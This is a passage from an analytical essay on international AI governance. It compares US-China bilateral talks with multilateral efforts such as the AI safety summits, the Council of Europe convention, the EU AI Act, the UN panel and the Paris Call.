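Trump and Xi have another chance to talk at the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. On 5 December, AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) quoted Trump as saying that Xi would come. No AI agreement for the meeting had been announced by then. An agreement by the G20 itself looks unlikely because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that Washington had stripped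 down the summit's agenda, which would make the summit mainly a setting for the Trump-Xi meeting.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first global summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. The signatories promised to study the risks together, but each remained free to choose its own policies.

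At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement saying they would try to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks. They hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit in Paris. China did not sign the statement.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a more specific promise in Seoul. Each said it would define an intolerable level of risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. This would be a real limit if companies kept to it, but the commitment is voluntary and each company chooses its own threshold. In Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment, groups invested little when players chose their own commitments and nobody enforced them, which suggests caution about such promises.

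At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments did not agree on common thresholds. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on voluntary cooperation that dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. The summits had grown larger but had moved away from the question of when to stop development.

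### A binding convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Unlike the declarations, it binds the states that ratify it. They must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, and address risks to all three from private companies' use of it. They must consider whether to ban particular uses, and report to one another on what they have done.

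However, the convention does little to restrain frontier development. It excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. It would therefore not cover a military project to build superintelligence or much of a company's work before release.

The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. This minimum participation clause is weak for restraining risky AI development because none of the five has to be able to build frontier AI. The United States signed the convention under Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

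The EU's AI Act is also binding, and it comes closer to regulating frontier developers across borders. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses systemic risks, and requires the developer to assess those risks and report serious incidents. It applies in 27 countries and to foreign companies that sell there. But it is the law of an existing union rather than an agreement between AI powers, and it allows developers to train larger models if they meet its requirements.

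### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but not tell governments to stop the work that causes it. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. When the assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that opposed them.

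The panel could still help address the lack of a shared assessment of risk, which Chatham House identified as an obstacle. Governments that distrust American or Chinese tests might accept the findings of a mixed group of scientists. But the panel cannot compel companies to provide the information it would need.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to go much further than they have so far. He wants them to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot require this, and the United States rejects global regulation of AI.

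### Two smaller groups

Countries joined the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The newsletter axrlab (2026) reports that 29 countries joined, while Asia Times (2026) reports 28 Chinese partnerships, mainly with countries in the Global South. The figures agree if the 29 include China.

Neither account mentions any obligation to slow AI development. Axrlab sees the organisation as a deliberate counterweight to American and European interests, and notes that China presents itself as a champion of open, shared AI. Such sharing may attract countries that want the technology, but it is not a side payment, because it does not depend on restraint.

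Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among those that did not sign.

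Direct promises by companies partly make up for the American government's absence, because some leading developers have accepted commitments that the other signatories could not impose on them. But a company that takes its promise seriously may fall behind Google, Meta or a Chinese rival. The words "where appropriate" also allow signatories to skip a test when it might delay an important release.

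### Can the two records be compared?

The agreements have different purposes, so counting them does not show whether bilateral or multilateral ones work better. The American and Chinese talks are mainly meant to prevent misunderstandings. The Council of Europe wanted to protect human rights, the UN panel is supposed to inform governments, and China's organisation promotes cooperation and access. The founders of these projects were not trying to cap AI training, so the lack of a cap does not by itself make any of them a failure.

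The agreements also have different members. The bilateral ones are, by definition, between the United States and China. Both countries also signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but at least one of them is missing from each of the Seoul and Paris summit statements, the convention, China's organisation and the Paris Call. If a group without one or both of them achieves little, the reason may be their absence rather than the group's size.

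The agreements also don't test whether structured bargaining helps. No text in the table offers a government a choice of specific limits paired with specific payments. The Washington and Shenzhen agreements came from open talks between two leaders and their officials, and the summit declarations came from talks among many governments. Governments didn't have to decide in either case how much compensation would make a burdensome limit acceptable.

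Rivals can agree quickly on small steps. Only about four months passed between the decision in Beijing to talk and the announcement of the incident channel. Larger groups can produce binding rules, although the Council of Europe did so by leaving out defence and most research. Both tracks have avoided the most demanding commitments, which fits the earlier argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that states tend to sign treaties that require little of them.

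A fairer comparison of bilateral and multilateral talks would require the United States and China to face the same demand in both, such as a cap on AI training with inspections. Neither government has publicly proposed such a cap to the other or to a larger group.
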